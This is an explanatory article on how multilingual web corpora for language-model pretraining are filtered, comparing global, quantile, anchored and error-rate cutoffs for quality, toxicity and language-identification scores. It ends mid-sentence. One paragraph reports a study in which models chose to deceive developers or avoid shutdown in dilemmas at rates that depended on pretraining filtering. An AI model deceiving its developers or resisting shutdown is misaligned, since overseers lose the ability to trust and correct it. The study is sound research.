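# Per-language and global cutoffs in multilingual pretraining data filters

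## How a multilingual web corpus is filtered and where cutoffs enter

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of these documents are web pages, usually taken from Common Crawl, a project that copies pages from the public web and releases them in periodic snapshots. The snapshots are unedited and contain text in well over a thousand languages, including newspapers and encyclopedias but also spam, keyword lists, pornography, garbled files and many copies of the same cookie notice. Developers therefore pass the pages through a series of filters before training. Most of these filters give each document a score, and the developer discards documents on the wrong side of a cutoff. Developers who filter many languages must choose between one cutoff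 for all of them (a global cutoff) and a separate cutoff for each (a per-language cutoff).

### Why developers filter at all

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a Common Crawl snapshot of the web. Training on bad text costs as much as training on good text, so discarding bad text saves money, and it also seems to produce better models. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained one-billion-parameter models on documents that a classifier had selected as well structured and rich in knowledge. These models matched the baseline's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after as little as 15% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model is trained on). The baseline used text that simpler rules had already cleaned.

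Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, measured the gain from each filtering stage by training separate models for each language on its output. In Arabic, the combined benchmark score rose from 21.7 with language identification alone to 22.1 after duplicates were removed, 24.2 after rule-based filtering and 25.2 after a final reweighting. In French, removing duplicates did not improve the score (18.3 before, 18.0 after), while the rules added almost four points. Filtering improves the models, but a step that helps one language may do little for another.

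### One page through the pipeline

FineWeb2 is the main multilingual case. Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dating from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. It contains 20 terabytes of text in 5 billion documents and covers 1,868 language-script pairs. Each pair is one language in one writing system, so Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and in Latin letters count separately. It excludes English, which an earlier corpus, FineWeb, covers. Designing a pipeline by hand for each of a thousand languages is not feasible, so the researchers wanted a single pipeline that would adjust itself to any language using that language's own statistics. The amount of text varies widely by language. Russian has 5.82 terabytes and Swahili 3.08 gigabytes, and only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents.

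Suppose the crawl contains a Swahili news report about a local election, stored as HTML. The pipeline checks the page's address against a blocklist of adult sites, then uses a program called trafilatura to extract the article from the surrounding menus and scripts. The blocklist check only tests whether the address is listed, so the page has no score yet.

Language identification comes next. GlotLID, a classifier with labels for 1,880 languages, gives the page its most probable language and a confidence between 0 and 1. The page stays only if its confidence reaches the cutoff. In FineWeb2 the cutoff for Swahili is 0.3, which removes 64.2% of the documents labelled Swahili. If the election report scores 0.4, it would pass this cutoff but fail the 0.5 cutoff that Wenzek and colleagues applied to every language, although they used a different classifier and its scores may not be comparable.

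News agencies sell the same story to many sites, so a dozen near-copies of it may exist. Deduplication compares documents by their overlapping runs of five words, groups the ones that are nearly identical and keeps one from each group. The cutoff sets how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Most pipelines leave this compute-intensive step until last. Penedo and colleagues ran it before the remaining filters so they could see how each one affected the finished data.

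The rule-based filters then compute about two dozen simple statistics and apply a limit to each. The statistics include the number of words, the average word length, the share of lines without closing punctuation and the share of text in repeated phrases. Some limits are the same for every language. For example, a document must have between 50 and 100,000 words and include at least two of its language's most common words. FineWeb2 resets other limits, such as those on average word length, for each language. The filters remove a 45-word bulletin even if its Swahili is good. At the end of the pipeline, 1,206,300 Swahili documents remain.

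FineWeb2 has no learned quality classifier, but other groups have added one. Messmer and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 20 languages, not including Swahili. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated a random 0.1% of the text in FineWeb2's hundred largest languages into English. They scored the translations with existing English classifiers, including one that rates educational value from 0 to 5, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% of documents in each language, which is about 120,000 for Swahili. Under this cutoff, the election report's rank among Swahili pages matters more than its score.

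A value filter scores text for a normative trait such as toxicity or hatefulness. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the usual methods into lists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words and trained classifiers, so the blocklist at the start of the pipeline was already a crude value filter. With a classifier, the cutoff determines how toxic a text may look before the filter removes it. An election report that quotes a candidate's ethnic insult could well look toxic, even if the reporter only meant to record it.

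After filtering, FineWeb2 "rehydrates" the corpus by repeating some of the deduplicated documents up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how many copies of a document the crawl contained and how often the filters removed documents with that many copies. Pages that appeared only once and pages with a very large number of copies tend to fail the filters most often, so they get no repeats, while those in between get more. The developer then sets each language's share of the training text. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the shares of the original corpus for their test models. Earlier cutoffs change the document shares when languages lose different fractions of their documents. If Swahili loses a larger fraction than Russian, its share falls relative to Russian's unless the developer deliberately makes up the loss.

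### Filtering for quality and filtering for values

A quality filter and a toxicity filter can run on nearly the same code, but they select for different things, and developers would detect their mistakes differently. A developer who doubts a quality cutoff can train a small model on each version of the data and compare benchmark scores, as Penedo and colleagues did hundreds of times. They note that their benchmarks do not measure bias or diversity, so the same procedure cannot show whether a value filter, such as one for toxicity, removed the right pages. A value cutoff determines which norms, topics and people appear in the training data, and even speakers of one language disagree about what to include, let alone speakers of many.

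*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students annotated a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The students agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers had oversampled sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for the web at large. The gap between the groups does not depend on the annotations, and it fits an earlier result. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models, tested the filtering strategies they described, and concluded that these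 strategies reduce harmful content but also leave vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

There is some direct evidence that removing a topic changes how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a word blocklist to remove text about AI systems, 9.30% of their pretraining data, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then gave it dilemmas in which an AI assistant could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. It picked the misaligned option 31% of the time, against 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered text. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9%. The experiment covers only one topic, in English. It is plausible that filtering out pages about religion, sexuality or family honour would also shift a model's norms, but the size of that shift is unknown.

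The two kinds of filter overlap. CCNet measured quality by resemblance to Wikipedia, which put blog comments written the way people speak at the bottom. Ranking text this way is a judgement about whose writing counts, even if no one intended it to be.

### Scores, rankings and cutoffs

Suppose the classifier for educational value gives the Swahili election report a score of 2.4 out of 5. If nine in ten Swahili documents score lower, the report ranks in the top tenth for its language. Whether the developer keeps it also depends on the cutoff, which is the lowest score or rank the developer accepts, so changing the cutoff can change whether the same report passes.

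A global cutoff of 3 applies to documents in all languages, so it removes the report. A developer might instead pool the documents from every language and keep the highest-scoring 10%. This is still a global cutoff, because it sets a single minimum score for all languages.

A quantile cutoff keeps or removes a fixed share of each language's documents. If the filter keeps 10%, the report stays because it is in the top tenth of the Swahili pages. Messmer and colleagues used this method, scoring every document and choosing a percentage to keep before calculating the matching threshold. The same percentage may not suit every language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), French and Spanish models did better on most benchmarks when the filter kept 15% rather than the default 10%.

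An anchored cutoff is set using texts whose quality is known and comparable in each language, such as translations of the same articles or pages that speakers have labelled. Suppose a set of articles scores 0.8 lower in Swahili translation than in English. That difference has nothing to do with the trait the classifier is supposed to measure, so an English cutoff of 3 corresponds to a Swahili cutoff of 2.2. The report stays again, this time because it is about as educational as an English page that would pass. This method requires somebody to translate or label reference texts in every language.

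FineWeb2 sets each language's cutoff for language identification with a formula based on the middle and spread of that language's confidence scores. Per-language cutoffs like this one are neither quantile nor anchored cutoffs.

### From CCNet to FineWeb2

In 2019, Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook found that their quality scores for web pages were not comparable across languages. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple statistical language model on Wikipedia and used it to compute the perplexity of web pages, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Low perplexity meant that a page read like Wikipedia. The perplexities were tightly clustered in some languages and widely spread in others, which the team attributed to the size of the Wikipedias rather than to a shortage of good pages. The English model was trained on 534 megabytes of text and the Gujarati model on 12. The team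 therefore set separate thresholds for each language, dividing its pages into three equal parts called head, middle and tail.

Text with lower perplexity produced better word representations. Those trained on the English head scored 77.9 on an analogy test, against 62.0 for the tail, and in Polish the gap was narrower, 65.3 against 59.9. The team still removed nothing based on perplexity, because they thought some of the tail could be useful for particular purposes. CCNet thus combined a global cutoff for language identification with quantile boundaries for quality, and let later users decide which parts to keep.

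Many later corpora were less flexible. Penedo and colleagues describe most earlier multilingual work, including CCNet, as using a "(mostly) fixed pipeline" across languages. That description fits CCNet's language identification step but hardly fits its perplexity split. A clearer example is mC4, a corpus of 101 languages whose builders dropped pages with fewer than three long lines.

ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, used human judgement instead. Native speakers of 13 languages adjusted the limits while looking at a few thousand sample documents, which comes close to anchoring, and the remaining languages inherited the results. In *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) objected that this was expensive and that the samples were too small. Some of the chosen limits lay almost outside the range of values in the full data, so those filters did nothing.

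CulturaX, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, uses percentiles instead of speakers to set its cutoffs. For each of twelve statistics, including perplexity, word repetition and language identification confidence, it removes documents below that language's 10th percentile if high values are good, or above the 90th if low values are good. Milder and harsher pairs of percentiles were also tried on a sample of languages, but this pair was judged to give the best data. Each statistic on its own therefore removes roughly a tenth of the documents in every language, however clean or dirty that language's web data is. A document is removed if it fails any one of the twelve, so the total loss can be well above a tenth, depending on how much the failures overlap.

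FineWeb2 adopted the idea of setting cutoffs from each language's statistics and tested several ways of doing so by training models on the filtered data. Its models beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. That comparison is between whole datasets with different snapshots and deduplication, so the per-language cutoffs explain only part of the improvement. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had tuned by hand still did better. The newer *DCAD-2000* (2025), which spans 2,282 languages, replaces hand-set thresholds with a search for anomalous documents. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) starts from FineWeb2's values and adapts them to how people write. For example, it allows Arabic pages with no closing punctuation, because informal Arabic web text often has none.

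## What each kind of cutoff holds equal between languages

Every rule for setting cutoffs holds something equal between languages and lets something else differ. CCNet split each language's pages into thirds by score, so the best-scoring third, called the head, held the same share of pages in every language. But the weakest page in the Gujarati head could score much better or much worse than the weakest in the English head. A single minimum score holds every language to the same standard, but languages then keep different shares of their pages.

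### The rules in symbols

Each document has a score s, where higher is better, and each language L has a cutoff t(L). The filter keeps a document in language L if s ≥ t(L). The cutoff rules differ only in how the developer sets t(L).

| Rule | Cutoff in language L | Held equal | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score (global) | t(L) = t | Lowest score accepted | Share kept |
| Same share (quantile) | t(L) = the (1 − r) quantile of L's scores | Share kept, r | Lowest score accepted |
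| Same standing (anchored) | t(L) = t + d(L), where d(L) is L's score offset | Quality needed to pass | Raw score and share kept |
| Same error rate | t(L) = the lowest cutoff at which at most a share e of kept documents are bad | Share of bad text among what remains | Share kept, and share of good text lost |
| Tuned by training | t(L) = the cutoff whose data train the best model | Nothing directly | Everything above |

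Developers can set the quantile rule's r directly or take it from English. In one of the rules that Penedo and colleagues tried for FineWeb2, each language loses the same fraction of its documents that the English limit removes in English. Another of their rules sets each language's cutoff as many standard deviations from that language's mean as the English limit is from the English mean. Both rules give the same cutoff if the two languages' distributions have the same shape, but if one has a longer tail, the second rule removes a different share of documents from each language.

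In the anchored rule, d(L) is the average score of the anchor texts in L minus the average score of equally good English texts. If the classifier underrates texts in L, d(L) is negative, which lowers the cutoff for L.

Unlike the other kinds of cutoff, one tuned by training is chosen for the resulting model's performance, without regard to comparability between languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Arabic models averaged 37.6% on benchmarks when the filter kept 56% of the documents, 37.1% when it kept 20%, and 37.0% when it kept 10%. These differences are small, given that changing only the classifier's random seed moved the Arabic average by 0.3 points. Repetition is a plausible reason for them, because the researchers had to repeat the 10% selection ten times and the 20% selection five times to fill the same training budget.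 The best cutoff for a language therefore depends on how much text it has and how long the developer trains, as well as on the quality of the text, so a tuned cutoff is not evidence that Arabic pages just above it are as good as French pages just above the French cutoff.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed in two languages, with mean 0 for English documents, mean −0.5 for documents in language B, and standard deviation 1 for both. The pool contains 990,000 English documents and 10,000 in B.

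A global cutoff of 1.28 keeps 10% of the English documents. A document in B must score at least 1.78 standard deviations above B's mean to pass, and only 3.75% do. The filter keeps about 99,000 English documents and 375 in B, so B's share of the corpus falls from 1% to about 0.38%.

The loss grows as the filter gets stricter. A cutoff of 0 keeps half of the English documents but would keep 31% of B's, about six-tenths of the English rate. A cutoff that keeps only the top 1% of English documents would keep 0.23% of B's, less than a quarter of the English rate. With a strict filter, a modest gap in average scores can remove most of the documents a language would have kept at the English rate.

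Keeping the best 10% of the whole pool gives almost the same result, because English makes up nearly all of the pool and so determines the cutoff. If B supplied half of the documents, the pooled cutoff would drop to about 1.07. The filter would then keep 14% of the English documents and about 6% of the B documents, although no document's score had changed.

A quantile cutoff that keeps 10% of each language falls at 1.28 for English and 0.78 for B, where it keeps 1,000 documents. Of these, 625 score between 0.78 and 1.28, and the choice between the two rules depends on whether those 625 belong in the corpus.

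The right cutoff for B depends on why B scores lower. If B's pages are as good as the English ones and the classifier scores them 0.5 too low because it saw little of B in training, the right cutoff is 0.78, and the global cutoff discards 625 of the 1,000 documents that should stay. If the classifier is accurate and B's web text is weaker because much of it is machine-translated advertising, the right cutoff is 1.28. A top-10% rule would then admit 625 documents that would have failed in English, and the average B document it kept would score about 1.25, below the minimum for an English document.

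### Why the scores alone cannot settle it

Both explanations produce the same scores, a bell curve centred on −0.5. The developer can compute the mean, the spread, every percentile and the whole histogram, and none of it will help to tell them apart. Let m(L) be the real difference in average quality between L and English. Then, since the English average is 0,

average score in L = m(L) + d(L).

The developer observes only the sum m(B) + d(B), which is −0.5. This could be 0 + (−0.5) if the classifier scores B's text too low, or −0.5 + 0 if the text is worse. If it were −0.2 + (−0.3), the right cutoff would be 0.98 and B would keep about 7% of its documents. A global cutoff is right if d(B) is zero. A quantile cutoff is right if good text is equally common in both languages, which in this example means that m(B) is zero. A developer who picks either rule without further evidence is guessing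 that one of these quantities is zero.

Anchors, here English documents translated into B, can show why B's web text scores lower. If the documents score 0.5 lower on average after translation, the classifier scores B lower for the same content. If they score the same, B's web text is weaker by the classifier's standard. This works only if the translations are as good as the originals, because a clumsy translation is worse text and would make the offset look larger than it is.

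Researchers who study educational and psychological tests faced this problem long before web filtering. They call a test measurement-invariant if people who are equal on the trait it measures have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. For a filter, this means that documents of the same quality have the same distribution of s in every language. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), a review of the testing debates, quotes a version that Scheuneman proposed in 1979 for single test questions, in which a question is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group.

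Applying this definition requires knowing which people have the same ability, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the best available measure is often the score on the whole test. Comparing people with equal total scores can reveal a question that is unusually hard for one group. The comparison is much less useful if every question is too hard for that group by the same amount, because the group's total scores are then too low as well. A developer who compared Swahili and English pages with equal classifier scores would have the same problem, so the evidence that two texts are equally good has to come from outside the classifier.

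The offset may also vary along the scale. A classifier could score poor Swahili pages correctly but score good ones 0.8 too low. Correcting by an average offset of 0.4 would then be wrong for both, and a cutoff near the top of the scale would still be too strict. A developer most needs anchors close to the cutoff, because the offset there is the one that matters.

### Good rankings can hide an offset

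Many evaluations of multilingual classifiers could not detect even a large offset between languages. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had people rate 511 English documents for educational value, then translated the documents into 35 languages. This produced a nearly ideal set of anchors, which they used to check whether classifiers ranked the documents correctly within each language. Their measure, Spearman correlation, compares only rankings, so if a classifier gave every Maltese document one point less, its correlation for Maltese would not change.

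The same limitation applies to the toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages in *Omnilingual MT*. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 of those languages and report an average chance of 0.86 that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one. Within a language, this figure also stays the same if all scores shift together. They leave the choice of cutoffs to later users and suggest that cutoffs might be tuned by language.

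Ali and colleagues found that fixed cutoffs transfer poorly between classifiers. They trained three classifiers on ratings from different language models, and the three ranked documents very similarly (correlations above 0.87) but used different parts of the scale. They therefore replaced cutoffs such as "3 or more" with percentiles computed for each classifier. This is sound because all three scored the same documents, so any difference in their averages had to come from the classifiers. Swahili and English web pages are different documents, so a difference in their average scores could also come from the pages. The argument for percentiles therefore applies across languages only if their pages are equally good, which is disputed.

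### What happens when error rates are equal

With labelled texts, a developer can avoid the problem by setting each language's cutoff according to the mistakes it produces. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in deployed classifiers. Three commercial systems sorted 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 language versions, by what the user wanted. A system's answer was accepted if its confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise the request went to a person. OpenAI's system accepted 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones.

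Some of that gap reflects lower accuracy outside English. To account for this, the researchers looked only at translated pairs of requests that a system had sorted correctly in both English and the other language. The English version still passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average depending on the system. The remaining gap looks very much like a score offset.

Yao and colleagues then fitted a separate cutoff for each language so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. This widened English's lead, and the system accepted 17.3 to 18.9 points more requests in English than the average for the other languages. Moving a cutoff changes how many answers pass but doesn't make a system better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so where the system is worse at this, holding errors at 5% means rejecting more correct answers. A filter that guaranteed equally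 clean text in every language would similarly discard more good documents in the languages its classifier handles badly, which are likely to be the ones with the least text to spare.

Fitting the cutoffs is also uncertain. With 500 labelled requests per language, about half of the fitted cutoffs exceeded the 5% limit on new requests, as expected when each cutoff sits right at the limit. Translating every request into English before sorting it worked better for the offset, cutting the gap at 0.9 to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points at equal error rates. The mechanism should carry over to data filters, but the sizes may not, because web pages are longer than these requests and their quality is more debatable than whether a request was sorted correctly.

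### The case for one standard

The best argument for a global cutoff comes from research on fairness in lending and criminal justice. Suppose a document has probability p of being good. Keeping it brings a benefit b if it is good and a cost c if it is bad. The developer gains by keeping it when pb is larger than (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (b + c).

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version of this rule for bank loans and pretrial detention. Its formula does not include a person's group. If benefits and harms are the same for everyone, people with the same risk should get the same decision, and using a different cutoff for one group makes the overall result worse. By the same reasoning, a developer who drops a better English page to make room for a weaker page in B ends up with a weaker web corpus.

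On this view, neither unequal retention rates nor unequal averages among the documents that pass are a sign of unfairness. In the worked example, the English documents above 1.28 average about 1.75 and those in B about 1.68, because B has fewer documents far above the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about error rates, which generally differ between groups under a single cutoff if the groups' real risks differ. Forcing the rates to match can require a decision-maker to treat some low-risk people as high-risk. Similarly, if a language really does contain more spam than others, keeping the same share of its documents means keeping more spam. A toxicity filter that removes a fixed share from every language can remove harmless pages from languages with little toxic content.

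The argument is about probabilities, though, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) uses "single-threshold fairness" to mean one threshold on the true probability. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would be stricter with women than with men of the same risk.

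The judge could subtract two points from women's scores and keep one cutoff, or leave the scores alone and set the women's cutoff two points higher. The decisions would be the same, because s − d(L) ≥ t is equivalent to s ≥ t + d(L). So when scores carry an offset, the argument for a common standard supports anchored cutoffs. It supports a global cutoff on raw scores only if somebody has checked that there is no offset.

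Researchers could check the Broward County scores because there were records of who reoffended. Even these records are imperfect because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Web pages have no later outcome to compare with their scores, so developers have to rely on translations or people's judgements. A rater who marks down informal writing would build that preference into the anchors.

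### The case for separate cutoffs

Unlike a global cutoff, a quantile cutoff only requires the classifier to rank documents correctly within each language. The scores can change in any way that preserves their order, and the same documents will pass. This helps because a classifier can rank documents well but give them scores that are far too high or too low. For example, a classifier trained on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, but scored nine in ten of them below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A global cutoff of 0.5 would have removed nearly all the French text.

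The benefit of a good document can also differ by language. A model that has read 99,000 good English documents probably gains little from one more, while a model with 375 documents in B may gain a lot. Suppose b equals c for English, so that the developer keeps documents with at least an even chance of being good. If a good document in B is worth three times as much and a bad one does the same harm, the formula that supported a common standard now puts the cutoff for B at 0.25, even with perfectly accurate scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such exceptions. They mention lending standards that differ by group to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and university admissions, where a diverse student body may benefit all students.

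A developer may also want equal coverage for its own sake. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite earlier work showing that, if a decision-maker must select the same proportion of each group, the most useful rule has a different cutoff for each. In a language filter, that rule keeps the best r percent of each language. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves more generally that a rule uses group-specific cutoffs if neither its usefulness nor its score on a fairness measure can be improved without worsening the other. Those cutoffs can be equal, so the theorem does not rule out a global one. It also does not determine how much usefulness a developer should give up for equality.

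Either kind of cutoff can be a mistake in the worked example. If the developer uses a global cutoff and the classifier was scoring B's documents too low, B loses 625 of the 1,000 documents it should have kept. If the developer uses a quantile cutoff and B's text really is weaker, the same 625 documents enter the corpus. They make up only 0.6% of the total, so the harm to the model as a whole is probably slight, but they are five-eighths of its training text in B, which matters to a developer who cares how well the model works in B. For a small language without anchors, it seems reasonable to prefer a looser cutoff, at least for quality. For toxicity, letting in bad documents may do more harm than losing good ones.

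### The older dispute over test scores

In the United States, the argument over separate cutoffs began with college admissions and hiring tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if predictions from a common formula are consistently too low for its members. Cleary compared SAT scores with later grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias against Black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so a lower average score was poor evidence that the test underrated them. Hutchinson and Mitchell add, however, that the grades may have been more biased than the test.

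In the early 1970s, Robert Thorndike shifted attention from the test itself to how it was used. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group, and was willing to use different cutoffs to achieve this. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a criterion under which the same proportion of those selected would succeed in each group. Linn's criterion corresponds to the equal-error rule in the table above. Cole's would keep the same share of good documents in every language, which is probably closer to what speakers of a small language would ask for.

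Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. No better formula will remove the conflict, and by 1976 Linn was urging colleagues to deal openly with the values in their models. The criteria do converge as the test becomes more accurate.

Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (Wisconsin Attorney General, 1992). It was meant to stop "race-norming", the practice of changing scores by group, which is similar to a quantile cutoff. Courts have been more accepting outside hiring. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved separate risk tools for men and women in 2016, on the ground that they made the estimates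 more accurate.

The parallel with web filters is statistical, and it has limits. A job applicant has a personal claim to fair treatment, unlike a web page. The people affected by a filter are mostly the speakers who will later use the model, and a cutoff that treats individual pages unequally may serve them better. After filtering, a developer also has options that an employer lacks, such as repeating the best pages in B or giving B a larger share of training. Either could restore B from 0.38% to 1% of the training text without lowering the cutoff, but the model would train on the same 375 documents several times, and anything found only in the other 625 would still be missing.

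## Setting the language-identification cutoff

Language identification is the first step that scores a page, and every later per-language cutoff depends on the label it assigns. Keeping the best 10% of Swahili pages achieves little if most pages labelled Swahili are in another language. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language either drop out or end up in a related language's corpus, so a small language can disappear before any quality filtering.

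Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 from the Common Crawl documents that an earlier language-identification cutoff had excluded from the English corpus FineWeb. That cutoff kept documents that an older classifier rated as English with a confidence of at least 0.65, about 40% of the total. If the classifier mislabeled a page in Nigerian Pidgin as English with at least that confidence, the page never reached FineWeb2.

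### What the confidence score measures

FineWeb2 uses a later version of the classifier that Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GlotLID*. They collected 289 million sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks, translations and religious texts, and set aside 85% for training. The classifier represents each word and each run of two to five characters in a text as a vector, averages the vectors, and converts the average into a probability for each label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence score.

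Because the classifier's scores sum to 1 across languages, closely related languages have to share that total. A well-written Bosnian page might score 0.45 for Bosnian, 0.40 for Croatian and 0.15 for Serbian, while a Thai page scores near 1 because Thai has no close relative among the labels. A global cutoff of 0.5 would remove the Bosnian page even though its label is right. This score offset is a reason to give languages with close relatives a lower cutoff.

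The training sample distorts the score in another way. Kargaran and colleagues oversampled small languages, drawing sentences in proportion to each language's share raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 10,000 times less text than another appears only about 16 times less often. This helps the classifier find rare languages, but it probably also makes it assign their labels too often. On test sentences from the same sources as the training data, confidence matched accuracy fairly well, except at some low scores. On the web, where almost every page is in a large language, a score of 0.8 for a rare language is likely to be right much less than 80% of the time. This is a reason to give rare languages a higher cutoff, and many of them also have close relatives.

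### One number or a rule

mC4 contains only pages that the CLD3 classifier labeled with a confidence of at least 0.7, whatever the language. CC-100, a corpus made with the CCNet pipeline, used a cutoff of 0.5 and a different classifier. Kargaran and colleagues mention that 0.5 and 0.7 are the two preset values in CLD3's code, so mC4's cutoff may have been a default. They found that 0.7 rejected far too much text with classifiers of GlotLID's type, and tested 0.3 and 0.5 instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) also used one cutoff for all languages, but lowered it from 0.8 to 0.6. Its pipeline filtered whole documents, where earlier versions had filtered lines, and the lower cutoff partly made up for the text lost by this change.

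The translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) set its cutoffs from the distribution of scores in each language. In most languages, scores rarely fell below 0.5, and the team used 0.5 as the default. The team raised the cutoff to 0.9 for high-resource languages, because they would still have enough text. For languages whose scores rarely rose above 0.5, the team put the cutoff at the peak of the distribution, between 0.2 and 0.4, hoping to collect a useful amount of text.

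Penedo and colleagues turned this kind of judgement into a formula:

t(L) = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The median and standard deviation are computed from the confidence scores of all documents labelled L. If a language has a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.13, its cutoff is 0.82. If the subtraction gives less than 0.3, the cutoff is set to 0.3, and if it gives more than 0.9, the cutoff is set to 0.9. Swahili's median is about 0.186, which is below 0.3 even before the subtraction, so its cutoff is 0.3.

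Unless that lower limit applies, the cutoff is below the median, so the filter keeps at least half of the documents labelled L, even if nearly all of them are in another language. The formula uses only the scores, including those of the mislabelled documents.

### What the training runs found

To choose the cutoffs, Penedo and colleagues trained a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each combination of language and cutoff. They trained 61 models across nine languages, each on 30 billion tokens, and averaged the benchmark results into a score where 0 means random guessing.

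| Language | Cutoff from formula | Best-scoring range | Documents removed at formula's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.881 | 0.883–0.900 | about 5% |
| Chinese | 0.742 | 0.895–0.937 | 15–20% |
| French | 0.820 | 0.750–0.932 | 12–15% |
| Hindi | 0.683 | 0.483–0.557 | 20–25% |
| Russian | 0.900 | 0.8 and above | 3–5% |
| Swahili | 0.300 | 0.186–0.544 | 64.2% |
| Telugu | 0.700 | 0.701 | about 25% |
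| Thai | 0.900 | 0.900–0.961 | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 0.875 | 0.866 and above | 10–14% |

The researchers count the formula's value as within the best range for seven of the nine languages, all except Chinese and Hindi. The Arabic and Telugu values are actually just below their ranges, but by margins too small to matter. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the formula after seeing these results, so the seven matches show how well it fits these languages but don't test it on new ones.

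In Arabic the score was 14.9 with no cutoff, 15.2 at 0.7, 15.4 at 0.883, 16.1 at 0.9 and 15.2 at 0.968. Most of the 0.7-point gain between 0.883 and 0.9 is probably chance, because the higher cutoff removes only another 0.4% of the documents, which could hardly improve a model that much. Turkish scores also fell from 10.3 to 9.3 when a slightly higher cutoff removed another 1.1% of documents, then recovered at the next cutoff.

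Hindi scored 9.7 with no cutoff and 9.8 at its two best cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.752, which removed 30% of the documents, also gave 9.7. Only the cutoff of 0.862, which removed half the documents, brought the score down to 8.7, the lowest of the eleven runs. The formula's miss in Hindi therefore means little, because no cutoff is clearly best over most of the range.

The effect is larger in Swahili. Models trained with cutoffs of 0.167 or lower scored between 8.7 and 9.7. The score was 10.9 at both 0.186 and 0.3, and 11.6 at 0.544, the highest cutoff tried. Penedo and colleagues nevertheless write that a cutoff of around 0.3 performs best. The results support discarding at least half of the documents labelled Swahili, but they do not settle the choice between 0.3 and 0.544. The scores at those two cutoffs differ by 0.7 points, which is no more than the doubtful jump in Arabic, and the cutoffs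 keep similar amounts of text, 35.8% and 30% of the documents.

The researchers measured chance variation separately, by training four models on unfiltered text with different random seeds. Except for tasks where the model writes its own answer, they accepted a benchmark only if its average score was at least 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. A benchmark with 40% accuracy could therefore pass with a standard deviation as large as two points. Averaging many benchmarks reduces this variation, but a half-point difference between single runs is still weak evidence. Repeating the Swahili runs with several seeds would be more informative than testing a finer grid of cutoffs.

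### Why a loose cutoff can hurt a small language

A low cutoff saves correctly labelled pages, but it also lets in other languages. For a small language these can outnumber the real pages, as Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language ID in the Wild* with a short formula. Let x be the language's true share of the web, r the share of its pages that the classifier finds (recall), and f the share of all other pages that it wrongly gives this label (the false-positive rate). The share of the resulting corpus that really is in the language, its precision, is

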